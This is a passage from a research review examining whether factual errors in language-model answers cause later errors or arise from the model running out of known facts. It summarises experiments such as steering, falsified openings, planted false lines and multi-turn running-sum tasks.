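3. At or just after each such place, the program adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens. The adjustment cut the variance of δ to between half and three quarters of its former value and kept the average the same.
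4. Claude checked the claims in the rest of both answers.

The share of unsupported claims fell for all six models:

| Model | Normal | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 61% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 12% |

Chakrabarti reports relative reductions of 35 to 74 percent. The answers did not become shorter, and the number of claims changed by less than 10 percent. Increasing the variance instead of reducing it did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the direction of the adjustment mattered, not just the interruption. The reported reductions are upper estimates because Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. For four of the six models, the test used only about 20 answers.

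The experiment may also be weak evidence about propagation. The program intervened on 16 to 48 tokens in answers of about 256 tokens, so the larger model influenced the text throughout. That could prevent new errors as well as errors that grow out of earlier ones. Keeping the average of δ fixed limits how much of the larger model's knowledge leaks into the answer, but the larger model still determines which tokens become less likely.

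A narrower version of the experiment addresses the question more directly. It changed only the tokens between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors. However, Chakrabarti used only answers in which the second claim had been unsupported, so any change that made the model write that claim again would have produced a supported one some of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the change prevented 33 to 39 percent of second errors, but the table of consecutive claims shows that about half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are supported anyway. The experiment needed a comparison with random changes of the same size.

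The study has other limitations. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so they could not reconsider a claim before writing it. No person checked a sample of Claude's labels, though a separate signal computed from the models' probabilities agreed with them moderately well (AUROC of about 0.7). The method also requires access to a stronger model's probabilities at every token. Deployed systems don't normally have this access, and a company that did could use the stronger model to write the answer instead.

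### Follow-on errors and the model's own uncertainty

Many detectors look for signs that a model is unsure, and Chakrabarti argues that they miss errors that follow other errors. At the first unsupported claim in an answer, the model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply, but half of the increase disappeared within one token. The variance of δ took 3 to 5 tokens to fall by half, so the smaller model seemed confident again while its predictions still differed from the larger model's. This difference lasts only a few words, so it is little evidence of what happens one or two sentences later.

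For Qwen3-14B, 40 percent of the tokens between two unsupported claims had both high confidence and a high variance of δ, compared with 23 percent when the second claim was supported. The difference was much less consistent among the smaller Qwen3 models, and it was slightly reversed for the 1.7B model.

The paper also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. A high value is a warning sign. In four Qwen3 models, average entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones, so a detector that misses them would miss most errors.

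Part of the drop may come from how the test adapted semantic entropy to single claims. The test classified each of 25 other answers to the same prompt as agreeing with the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and the entropy was high if the answers were split. If none of 25 other biographies of Ellingrud mentions a speech, all 25 are neutral, so the speech gets an entropy of zero, the same as a fact that all 25 confirm. Follow-on errors are often about details that other answers don't mention. A detector that counted how many answers confirm the claim would flag the speech as suspect.

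The comparison also leaves out supported claims. Lower entropy makes follow-on errors harder to catch only if it makes them harder to distinguish from true claims, and Chakrabarti does not report an AUROC or similar measure, which would be needed to test this.

### A study that found no rise

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, looked at where false claims occur in answers while testing ways to detect them. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the WildHallucinations prompts and used a larger Llama model to check the claims against documents. They plotted the share of false claims by relative position for answers with up to 6 claims and for answers with 7 to 12, and saw no systematic rise towards the end. They had too few longer answers to draw conclusions about them.

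This directly contradicts *Reliability Scales Inversely*. In that paper's fit, the same model's error rate on the same benchmark rises from about 45 percent to about 87 percent. Length probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies used short answers.

The choice of topics may explain some of the difference. Chakrabarti used 48 topics of medium difficulty and excluded those on which models get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. The error rate on the excluded topics has little room to change, so including them flattens the average curve. Vazhentsev and colleagues drew on nearly 8,000 prompts and did not filter them by difficulty.

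They also removed the roughly one-fifth of claims that did not make sense on their own. Their filter rejects claims that don't name the person, such as "He rose to international fame", and errors that follow from earlier ones often take this form. The two studies also used different checkers. The flat curve was a side result, reported without an estimate of the slope, so it is weaker evidence than the fits for 11 models. It still shows that the steep rise in those fits may not hold for every mix of subjects or every way of selecting claims.

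### Why a rising error rate does not reveal its cause

In ordinary text, the kind of fact being stated changes with position. A biography usually opens with the person's profession and main achievements and leaves minor awards and relatives, which far fewer training documents mention, for later. Facts exhaustion, where the model runs out of facts it knows well, can therefore look like propagation, where earlier errors cause later ones.

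Suppose a model is 95 percent accurate on the ten best-documented facts about an explorer, 80 percent accurate on the next ten and 50 percent accurate on the ten after that. If it lists them in this order, its error rate rises from 5 to 50 percent, even though no claim affects any other. If it listed them in reverse, the error rate would fall. Giving each answer its own baseline, as Chakrabarti did, does not solve this problem, because the baseline accounts for differences between explorers and these facts are all about the same one.

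Checking methods can add to the measured rise in errors. The checker used by Spataru and colleagues extracted five supported claims from the words "Iggy Azalea (born 7 June 1990) is a rapper and singer", including the claim that she was born. Openings contain many claims this easy to support. A true but minor detail near the end is also less likely to appear in Wikipedia or another reference source, so the checker is more likely to mark it as unsupported.

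Facts exhaustion could explain both the early drift points in the Llama 2 biographies and the linear rise in errors in the Qwen3 biographies. So could false claims that cause further errors throughout the rest of the answer. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to change the order of the facts or vary whether the earlier text is true.

### Error rates in current models

The models in these studies make far more errors than the best current chatbots. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that 0.8 percent of the model's claims were wrong on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and that 5.8 percent of its answers contained at least one major error. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 1.5 and 8.8 percent.

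OpenAI tested its newer GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. The improvement was largest at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that the results do not show how often Astra is wrong in everyday use, because these conversations are unusually prone to errors.

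Anthropic's recent figures are for short questions, not long texts. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, when answering questions from memory, declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 12.1 percent of a set of multilingual factual questions wrong and answered "Unsure" to 55.2 percent.

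These results don't show whether errors become more common towards the end of an answer, and at such low rates a rise would be hard to detect. If GPT-5.2's error rate, which averaged 0.8 percent, rose from 0.5 percent at the beginning of an answer to 1.1 percent at the end, researchers would need to check about 3,500 claims from the beginnings of answers and 3,500 from the ends to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, even if the claims were independent of each other.

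## Experiments that change the length or the opening of an answer

Zhao and colleagues ran the most complete set of experiments meant to separate facts exhaustion from error propagation, all with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their results are strong evidence against errors building up over a whole answer. They consider facts exhaustion the main cause of the decline, but the result of their direct test of it could have another explanation.

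### Longer answers about the same subjects

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore set and told it to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Nothing else in the prompt changed. They did the same for 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Boston Tea Party. A program looked for support for each claim in Wikipedia and then in Google results.

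The factual precision of the biographies fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500. If the number of claims per word is the same at every length, even these small drops mean that the number of false claims grows faster than the text. A 500-word biography would then have almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one, but less than five times as many true ones.

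The extra errors seem to come after the first hundred words. If each longer biography contains the material of the shorter one plus something new, the error rate is 5.5 percent in the first hundred words, about 10 percent in the second hundred and about 11 percent in the remaining three hundred. The pattern is similar in biographies of the model's default length, where the checker found support for 97.1 percent of claims in the first sentence, 92.0 percent in the second and 90.8 percent in all the text after the first sentence.

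Most of the decline therefore happens early, which fits a slightly different version of facts exhaustion from the gradual one Zhao and colleagues describe. GPT-4o seems to start with a few very well-known facts about each person and then draw on a large supply of moderately reliable ones.

### Tests of error propagation

The first test of propagation used the order of true and false claims in ordinary biographies. Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for an unsupported claim, and computed how strongly claims k places apart are correlated:

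rₖ = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the value for claim t and x̄ is the average for that biography. The result is near 0 if errors fall independently and positive if they come in runs. It was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims two to eight places apart. For neighbouring claims, the result was also about 0.10 with GPT-3.5, and it was 0.18 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

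The two-state model predicts this pattern. In the model, the correlation between neighbouring claims is q − p, the extra risk that a claim is false when the one before it is false. Between claims two apart, the correlation is (q − p)², so a value of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01. The share of all false claims that propagation adds is also q − p. On this reading, about a tenth of GPT-4o's false claims exist because the claim before them was false.

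That estimate could be too high or too low. A checker that splits one mistake into several claims creates runs of errors, which raises the correlation. Subtracting each biography's average lowers it, by about 0.02 in a biography of sixty claims and by much more in a short one. In Marta Ellingrud's five-claim biography, the correlation between neighbours is −0.47, even though the speech depends on the medal. The test would also barely detect a slow accumulation of errors. If the error rate rose steadily from 3 to 12 percent over an answer, the correlations would increase by only about 0.01.

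The second test changed the opening of the biography:

1. GPT-4o wrote a biography, and the researchers kept only its first sentence.
2. A further prompt asked for a small error in that sentence, such as a wrong date or place, that left its main point intact. They repeated this step three times to get enough errors.
3. GPT-4o completed the biography from the original sentence and, separately, from the falsified one. The prompt told it to leave the first sentence alone and to include only accurate information.

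Harrison Ford's date of birth, for example, moved from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. These were the shares of supported claims:

| Part of the biography | Original opening | Falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The second sentence became slightly less accurate, but the later text as a whole became slightly more accurate. The biography of radio host Mike Trivisonno shows how this can happen. The falsified opening placed him in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. In the next sentence, GPT-4o wrote that he was best known for a talk show in Cleveland, and it ended the biography by calling him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. It also left out his date of birth, which it had got wrong in the normal version.

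This is good evidence that errors don't build up over the whole text. In one of the models described earlier, every false claim raises the risk for all later claims by 5 percentage points. If the first sentence holds four claims, the falsified version has about 0.5 more false claims than the original, so under that model later precision should have fallen by about 3 points.

This test would not have detected short-range propagation of errors. With a correlation of 0.1, one extra false claim leads to about 0.11 further false claims. Spread over the roughly sixty claims that followed the first sentence, that lowers precision by 0.2 points, less than the difference observed in the opposite direction.

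The kind of error also matters. Little else in a biography depends on whether an actor was born in 1942 or 1943, but an invented medal can lead to further inventions, such as a ceremony, a speech and a reason for the award. The false sentence also came from the user's prompt rather than GPT-4o's own answer, and the instruction to be accurate may have made the model more likely to rely on facts it had learned. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can avoid building on a small mistake about a person it has some information about, but not what happens after a large invention about an obscure person.

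### Tests of long context and facts exhaustion

Zhao and colleagues tested whether length alone reduces accuracy by asking for biographies in two sections. The first covered early life or personal life and varied in length. The second was always 200 words about the person's career, and they checked only that section. When the first section covered early life, 92.50 percent of the career claims were supported after 100 words and 92.26 percent after about 400. When it covered personal life, the figure rose from 92.49 percent after about 150 words to 92.79 percent after 450.

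The result also bears on whether earlier errors cause later ones. In a related experiment, when GPT-4o wrote 400 words about early life or personal life, more than one claim in six was unsupported. A long first section therefore contained several times as many false claims as a short one, all made by GPT-4o itself, yet the career section was just as accurate after either. False claims about a childhood home may have little effect on claims about a career, but if errors generally built up, the career section would have been less accurate after a long first section.

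*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), by contrast, found that among answers that had been equally accurate so far, accuracy was still lower after longer preceding text, although this effect soon levelled off. Later correctness was also strongly associated with the correctness of the earlier text. These are observed trends, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the two-section experiment, but they suggest that the lack of a length effect in GPT-4o's biographies may not hold generally.

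The test of facts exhaustion compared one topic with two. In the one-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words about their career. In the two-topic condition, it wrote 200 words about each in a single answer, once in each order. Both conditions therefore produced the same number of words on each topic. Precision was higher with two topics for every pair tested:

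| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% |

Gains ranged from 2.25 to 2.86 points. If the first 200 words on a topic are alike in both conditions, the error rate for early life and personal life rises from about 15 percent in those words to about 20 percent in the next 200. When asked for 400 words on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o wrote about the "vibrant and culturally rich environment" of Southern California, apparently because it was short of facts.

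However, the one-topic condition also produces longer runs of related claims. An invented school early in an account of someone's childhood can lead to an invented teacher later, and switching to the person's career interrupts that sequence. If errors propagate within a topic, the two-topic answers would therefore also be more accurate. Correcting the false claims in the first 200 words and letting the model write the next 200 would separate the explanations, because a model that has run out of facts should do no better after the correction.

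Facts exhaustion still seems more likely. The effect of errors spreading from one claim to the next would level off within the first few claims, so it could not make the second 200 words less accurate than the first. Errors could do that only if they affected much later claims on the same topic. The correlations show no sign of such errors, though they would not reveal a slow build-up.

An example that Zhao and colleagues offer in support of facts exhaustion is less convincing. The 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru falsely says that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which they present as a speculative detail that GPT-4o added to fill the space. But the 100-word version already gave a start date, February 2010, as did the 500-word version. His earlier appointment to the Jammu and Kashmir High Court is dated 1997, 1994 or 2000, depending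 on the requested length. In these cases, GPT-4o gave different answers to the same question rather than adding more obscure facts.

A stricter test fixes the set of facts in advance, so that models cannot give only the best-known ones. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, wrote five questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics and put them to 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, both separately and combined into one long request. Accuracy in the long answers still fell from 51.3 percent for the first fact requested to 30.1 percent for the fifth. Almost all the models were also more accurate when asked the questions one at a time.

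Running out of things to say cannot explain why a model answers a question correctly when asked it alone but wrongly when asked it in a list. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes it harder for a model to retrieve each fact. But an OpenAI model wrote the questions from the Wikipedia articles, and it may have started with the easier ones, so the 21-point drop probably overstates the effect of position.

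They also looked at runs of right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 45 percent to 24 percent after three errors in a row, and rose from 30 percent to 57 percent after four correct answers. Half the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, so how well the models knew each topic must explain much of this pattern.

### Repeating, defending and making new errors

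A false claim can have different consequences for the text after it, and the word "snowballing" tends to cover all of them. A model can repeat the claim. It can defend it, by inventing further claims that support it or fill in its details. Or it can make an unrelated error, which it might have made anyway. After Ellingrud's invented medal, the possibilities look like this:

| Later error | Example | If the medal had never appeared |
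|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Her obituary called her a winner of the Halvorsen Medal | Would not occur |
| Defending | In her speech on receiving the medal, she thanked her crew | Would not occur |
| Unrelated | She had three brothers (she had none) | Could still occur |

The experiments that report the strongest effects mostly measure repeating or defending, in settings that make one of them very likely.

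### Defending a wrong first word

Zhang and colleagues studied defending in 2023, with GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that a model cannot reliably answer in a single step:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
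- whether a list of twelve one-way flights contains a route between two cities (it never did)

The researchers designed the questions so that a wrong answer would need a specific false statement to support it, such as one about a factor, a senator or a flight. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 96 percent of the time and ChatGPT 98 percent of the time, and whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the answer. The researchers then took the false statement from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. For example, GPT-4 wrote that Senator John P. Hale of New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately where Hale had studied, it answered Bowdoin College.

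| Result | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: wrong answers | 82% | 68% | 31% |
| ChatGPT: own false statements recognised | 97% | 37% | about two-thirds |
| ChatGPT: wrong answers when reasoning first | 28% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4: wrong answers | 88% | 75% | 87% |
| GPT-4: own false statements recognised | 94% | 93% | 74% |
| GPT-4: wrong answers when reasoning first | 4% | 7% | 0% |

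Averaged over the three tasks, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own false statements and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. The models made the statements they later recognised as false because they had already committed to an answer, not because they lacked the relevant knowledge in every context.

The rates for primes may overstate how often the model recognised its mistakes, because "No" was both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the later question of whether the number is divisible by 13. A model that tends to say no to questions about numbers would get the later question right without recognising its mistake. This problem doesn't affect the results for senators and flights, where the model had to switch from yes to no.

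Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before they answered. Average error rates fell from 60 to 9 percent for ChatGPT and from 83 to 4 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 again recognised about 95 percent of its remaining errors when it checked them separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed a connection that did not exist and then planned a route through it. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 barely changed the results, since the first word was usually the same.

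*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compared true and false answers that a model gave to the same prompt, and found that they diverged at the first generated token. Copying internal activations from a false run into a true one produced an error 87.5 percent of the time, while copying in the other direction corrected the answer 33.3 percent of the time. In control tests the rates were 10 to 13 percent. The asymmetry may be partly because there are usually many wrong answers and only one right one.

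The yes-or-no questions from 2023 are close to a worst case for compounding errors, because the model must answer before doing any reasoning and everything that follows has to agree with that answer. Many current models reason before they reply, which removes most of that pressure. The rest of a biography also rarely depends so heavily on its first word, though a similar problem can occur when a model settles early on the wrong person or profession.

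### Repeating a planted line

*From Architecture to Output* measured repetition directly, using 111 simple facts such as national capitals, currencies and the writers of famous books. For each fact, the researchers hid a false version among true statements about other things, in a text of 9 or 31 lines, and then asked the model about that fact. One text about snow, cows and birds included the line "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

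They compared two families of small models trained on the same data. The Pythia models use attention, like nearly all commercial chatbots. The Mamba models use a different mechanism, called a state-space model, to carry information forward from earlier text. Apart from the smallest pair, which often failed to read the planted line at all, these were the shares of false lines that each model repeated from the longer texts:

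| Approximate size | Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 0.8 to 1 billion | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 95.5% | 76.3% |

On facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without the text, the Pythia models still repeated the text's falsehood in at least 92 percent of cases. When the Mamba models did not follow the text, they usually gave their original, correct answer.

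These numbers are weaker evidence about fabrication than they seem. The prompt instructed the model to answer "using ONLY what the text says", and the question began "According to the text", so Sydney was the right answer. The experiment shows that attention models reliably copy from their context when instructed to, which would help an early error survive in a long answer. It doesn't show that they treat the planted line as true. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions.

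*PHRBench* (2026) tested larger models without telling them to trust the text. It took 460 questions in chemistry, medicine, physics and programming and added either a true statement or a false one to each. It then sorted the responses to the false statements by whether the model accepted the statement, bypassed it or corrected it:

| Model | Correct answers, true statement | Correct answers, false statement | Accepted | Bypassed | Corrected |
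|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 41% | 55% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.5% | 48.4% | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 46.4% | 46% | 43% | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 33% | 28% | 39% |

Models often accepted the false statement, but far less consistently than in the planted-line experiment, where they nearly always repeated it. GPT-5.2's answers averaged only about 45 tokens, which leaves little room to dispute a premise. The type of falsehood also mattered. Models kept about 98 percent of their accuracy when the added statement was an outdated scientific theory, and lost the most when it misreported the conditions of the problem. They probably had enough background knowledge to reject the theory, but less to check a wrong condition. A false birth year for an obscure explorer is more like the wrong condition.

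### Replacing the first wrong fact

The second experiment in *From Architecture to Output* comes closest to correcting an early fabrication in a real answer. Three instruction-trained models answered 200 difficult questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In 111 of the answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then added details based on it. For instance, when asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp, GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had supposedly demonstrated the lamp.

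The researchers cut each answer off at the wrong fact, replaced that fact with the right one (here, Ichisuke Fujioka) and let the model continue. They also tried replacing it with a different wrong fact (here, the plausible name Shoichi Tanaka). With the right fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, and the average number of false or unsupported later claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75.

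Replacing the error with a different wrong fact worked just as well as replacing it with the right one. Among the 97 answers in which the model accepted both replacements, 54.6 percent were free of later errors after the right fact and 60.8 percent after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked the question again on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases, so unlike the errors studied by Zhang and colleagues, these were not statements that the models would have rejected separately.

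The fall from 92.5 percent may mostly reflect how the researchers chose the answers. They kept only answers with errors after the first wrong fact, and a fresh continuation of such an answer will tend to contain fewer errors whatever it starts from. That would explain why a second falsehood helped as much as the truth. Or the original wrong name may have led the model towards particular false details, so that replacing it with any other name helped. Either way, true openings did no better than false ones, which suggests that many of the later errors arose because the model lacked information about the subject. With 97 answers, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the truth.

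### Why small open models seem to snowball more

*Reliability Scales Inversely* treats its ratios of up to 1.71 as evidence that errors snowball, whereas Zhao and colleagues call propagation weak. The two papers disagree partly because they use different measures. The correlation estimates q − p, and on that measure the papers nearly agree for small open models. The gap q − p was 20 or 21 percentage points in three of the four Qwen3 models, and the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18.

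GPT-4o's correlation was lower, at about 0.1, but the effect looks large when expressed as a ratio of risks. With an overall error rate of 9 percent, this correlation implies that a claim has about an 8 percent chance of being false after a true claim and an 18 percent chance after a false one, or 2.2 times as high. Propagation would account for about a tenth of GPT-4o's false claims and at most about a fifth of those in the small models.

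The steering experiment in *Reliability Scales Inversely* removed 35 to 74 percent of unsupported claims, and a fifth is too little to explain that. Either false claims affect much more than the next claim, or most of the improvement came from the larger model's knowledge. The tests with falsified openings and two-section biographies are evidence against the first explanation in GPT-4o, but nobody ran them on the Qwen3 models.

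Small models may also be more vulnerable for reasons that have little to do with the arithmetic. They run out of reliable facts sooner, so their errors rise steeply within a few claims even if no error causes another. They are also less likely to challenge a false statement. In *PHRBench*, Qwen2.5 models corrected 8 percent of false statements at 1.5 billion parameters and 26 percent at 72 billion. The small models in the steering experiment also ran with their reasoning mode off, so, like GPT-4 in 2023, they answered without a separate reasoning step first.

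## Error carry-over in exact tasks and long conversations

Error propagation is hard to study in biographies. Checkers disagree about which claims are false and sometimes split one mistake into several, and the model may also be running out of facts as it writes. Some researchers therefore use tasks where each item has one computable answer, such as adding up a list of numbers. A program can mark thousands of these items without a human or AI judge.

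Exact labels matter a great deal for testing detectors because random labelling mistakes make good and bad detectors look more alike than they are. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* calculates how such mistakes affect AUROC when right and wrong items are equally common. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector appears to score only 0.90, while one that guesses still scores 0.5.

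The drawback is that these tasks require almost no knowledge beyond the prompt. A model fails at them by miscalculating or losing its place, whereas it usually gets a birth year wrong because it never learned the right one. The items also look alike, so a run of wrong ones gives the model a clear pattern to continue. Exact tasks can show that errors cause more errors, but the effect may be much smaller in biographies.

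### Corrupting and repairing earlier items

The same paper introduced SALT, a benchmark run on more than 50 models. Its six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a program and listing all the words of a certain kind in a passage. Models were more accurate early in an answer than later. When 15 percent of the items so far were wrong, models got only about 50 percent of the later items right.

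That last figure is a correlation, and it probably overstates propagation. It pools strong and weak models, and a weak model makes many errors both early and late. SALT also compares items by position, so a model that skips one item can have every later item marked wrong, even if those items are correct. When the researchers allowed for such shifts, scores rose, especially on a logical deduction task.

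They tested causation with a simpler task, in which the model translates a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G:

1. The model translated a sequence in the normal way.
2. The researchers chose one item in the translation and changed some of the items before it. They replaced wrong items with right ones, or right items with random wrong ones.
3. The model wrote the chosen item again, following the altered text.

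The right answer for an item depends only on the input, so changing earlier items never changes it. Any effect must come from the model's reaction to its own text. The next table separates the effect of the whole text so far from the effect of the last ten items, holding the other constant in each row:

| What the researchers changed | Effect of 10 points more correct items | Average effect of repairs | Average effect of corruption |
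|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct in the whole text so far | +3.7 points | +8 points | −21 points |
| Share correct in the last ten items | +1.9 points | +3 points | −16 points |

The correctness of the whole text mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten items. This resembles the account in which every false claim so far adds risk. In GPT-4o's biographies, by contrast, errors were almost uncorrelated beyond neighbouring claims. A likely reason for the difference is that a model translating DNA, unlike one writing a biography, has to keep its place in an input sequence. If it does this partly by matching its own output against the sequence, wrong items anywhere in the output could make it lose its place.

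Corruption did more harm than repair did good. Skipped items may explain part of the difference. After a skip, most later items are wrong because they are out of position, and repairing only some of them leaves a mix that matches neither the correct translation nor the shifted one. The planted random errors may also be more disruptive than the errors models make naturally.

The separate effect of length levelled off early, with 95 percent of the drop in accuracy occurring by about 67 items. The SALT paper calls this a bounded background effect, but it is large. Even when all the earlier text was correct, the estimated chance of getting the next item right fell from 92 percent at the start to about 23 percent in the longest answers. The researchers did not vary length experimentally, so this evidence is weaker than the results for corruption and repair. The correct translations averaged only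 about 97 items, so the levelling off is weak evidence about much longer texts.

### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied tasks that span many turns. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

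A wrong total doesn't make the next turn wrong, because the researchers scored only the change from one total to the next. Suppose the right total is 40 but the model wrote 43, and the next word is worth 12. If the model then writes 55, the total is still wrong but the turn counts as correct. A falling score therefore means the model is making new mistakes.

If every turn carried the same independent risk of error e, the model would have an even chance of getting through

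ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e)

turns without a mistake. That is 69 turns at a risk of 1 percent and 693 turns at 0.1 percent. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. The models did worse than their first turns suggested, however. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by turn 15. A constant risk would have to be at least 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result.

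To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history. But accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, even in larger models. Larger models may be better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including mistakes.

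This result helps explain why *Reliability Scales Inversely* found a larger relative rise in errors in bigger models. A bigger model can start more accurate and still be just as sensitive to its own mistakes. But the running sum is an extreme case, because the conversation consists almost entirely of earlier answers in the same format.

Sinha and colleagues also tried several remedies. They told models to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the models' context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on barely benefited. They often failed to check correctly, sometimes making new arithmetic errors. Taking a majority vote over several samples in each turn helped only marginally.

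Hiding old turns worked better. A Gemma 3 model stayed accurate for longer when its context contained only the most recent turns, and a shorter window helped more. The method suits this task because each step requires only the latest total and the next word. In a biography, each new sentence must also fit with the events already covered, so hiding earlier text could make the model repeat or contradict itself.

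Similar failures may occur in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs by AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. They found that the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake in roughly 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, a set of research and tool-use tasks, 33 percent on a simulated shopping site and 48 percent in a simulated household. These are rough estimates because the researchers had to judge what caused each failure.

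### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before each answer removed the carry-over in the running-sum task. At turn 100, Qwen3 models were about as accurate whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers. They suggest that training with rewards for correct results may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that deleting their reasoning from earlier turns may have helped. Asking models without this reward-based training to reason step by step did not remove the carry-over.

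The result does not hold for every task. In SALT, reasoning models also did worse after earlier errors, though most of the evidence for this is correlational. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model in SALT reasons first and then writes a long answer in one go, so it cannot reason separately before each item. The same is true of a chatbot that reasons before it writes a biography.

Failed attempts at the same problem can also affect later reasoning. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models and found that performance on eight reasoning tasks fell by 10 to 20 percent. The new solutions tended to contain errors similar in structure to those in the earlier attempts, even when a model had successfully checked the earlier attempt. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models became more likely to repeat mistakes as the context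 included more wrong answers, even when the researchers had picked those answers at random. A reasoning model can apparently ignore an old total when it calculates a new one, but it has more trouble ignoring a failed attempt at the same problem.

Reasoning still makes models much more accurate. When the SALT paper compared otherwise identical models, reasoning raised the share of correct items by about 78 percent in relative terms. But it also made the models' confidence, computed from token probabilities, less useful for finding the remaining errors. The main text reports a 23 percent fall in AUROC for this confidence score, while an appendix reports a median fall of about 5 percent, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

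The ranking was often poor to begin with. Within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, at best moderately better than guessing. Reasoning may make the ranking worse by removing low-confidence errors, which leaves mostly high-confidence ones. If so, a detector could perform worse on a model that makes fewer mistakes.

### Hundreds of unrelated questions

A conversation can be very long without errors building up. Jara--Mikolajczak, Lavergne and colleagues (2026), in *Robustesse des LLM dans les contextes longs*, asked seven open models up to 400 trivia questions in a row, leaving each model's earlier answers in the context. Error rates did not trend up or down. In a separate test, they filled the context with other questions and answers before asking a fixed set of 100 questions. Error rates stayed broadly stable up to 75,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.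 At 100,000 tokens, two of the smaller models made noticeably more errors, but the two largest did not.

The flat curves alone do not rule out propagation. In the two-state model, the error rate levels off within a few claims, and the published curves are averages over 20 turns, which would hide such a short rise.

The researchers therefore also replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones. If earlier errors had been causing later ones, this should have helped, but every model got worse:

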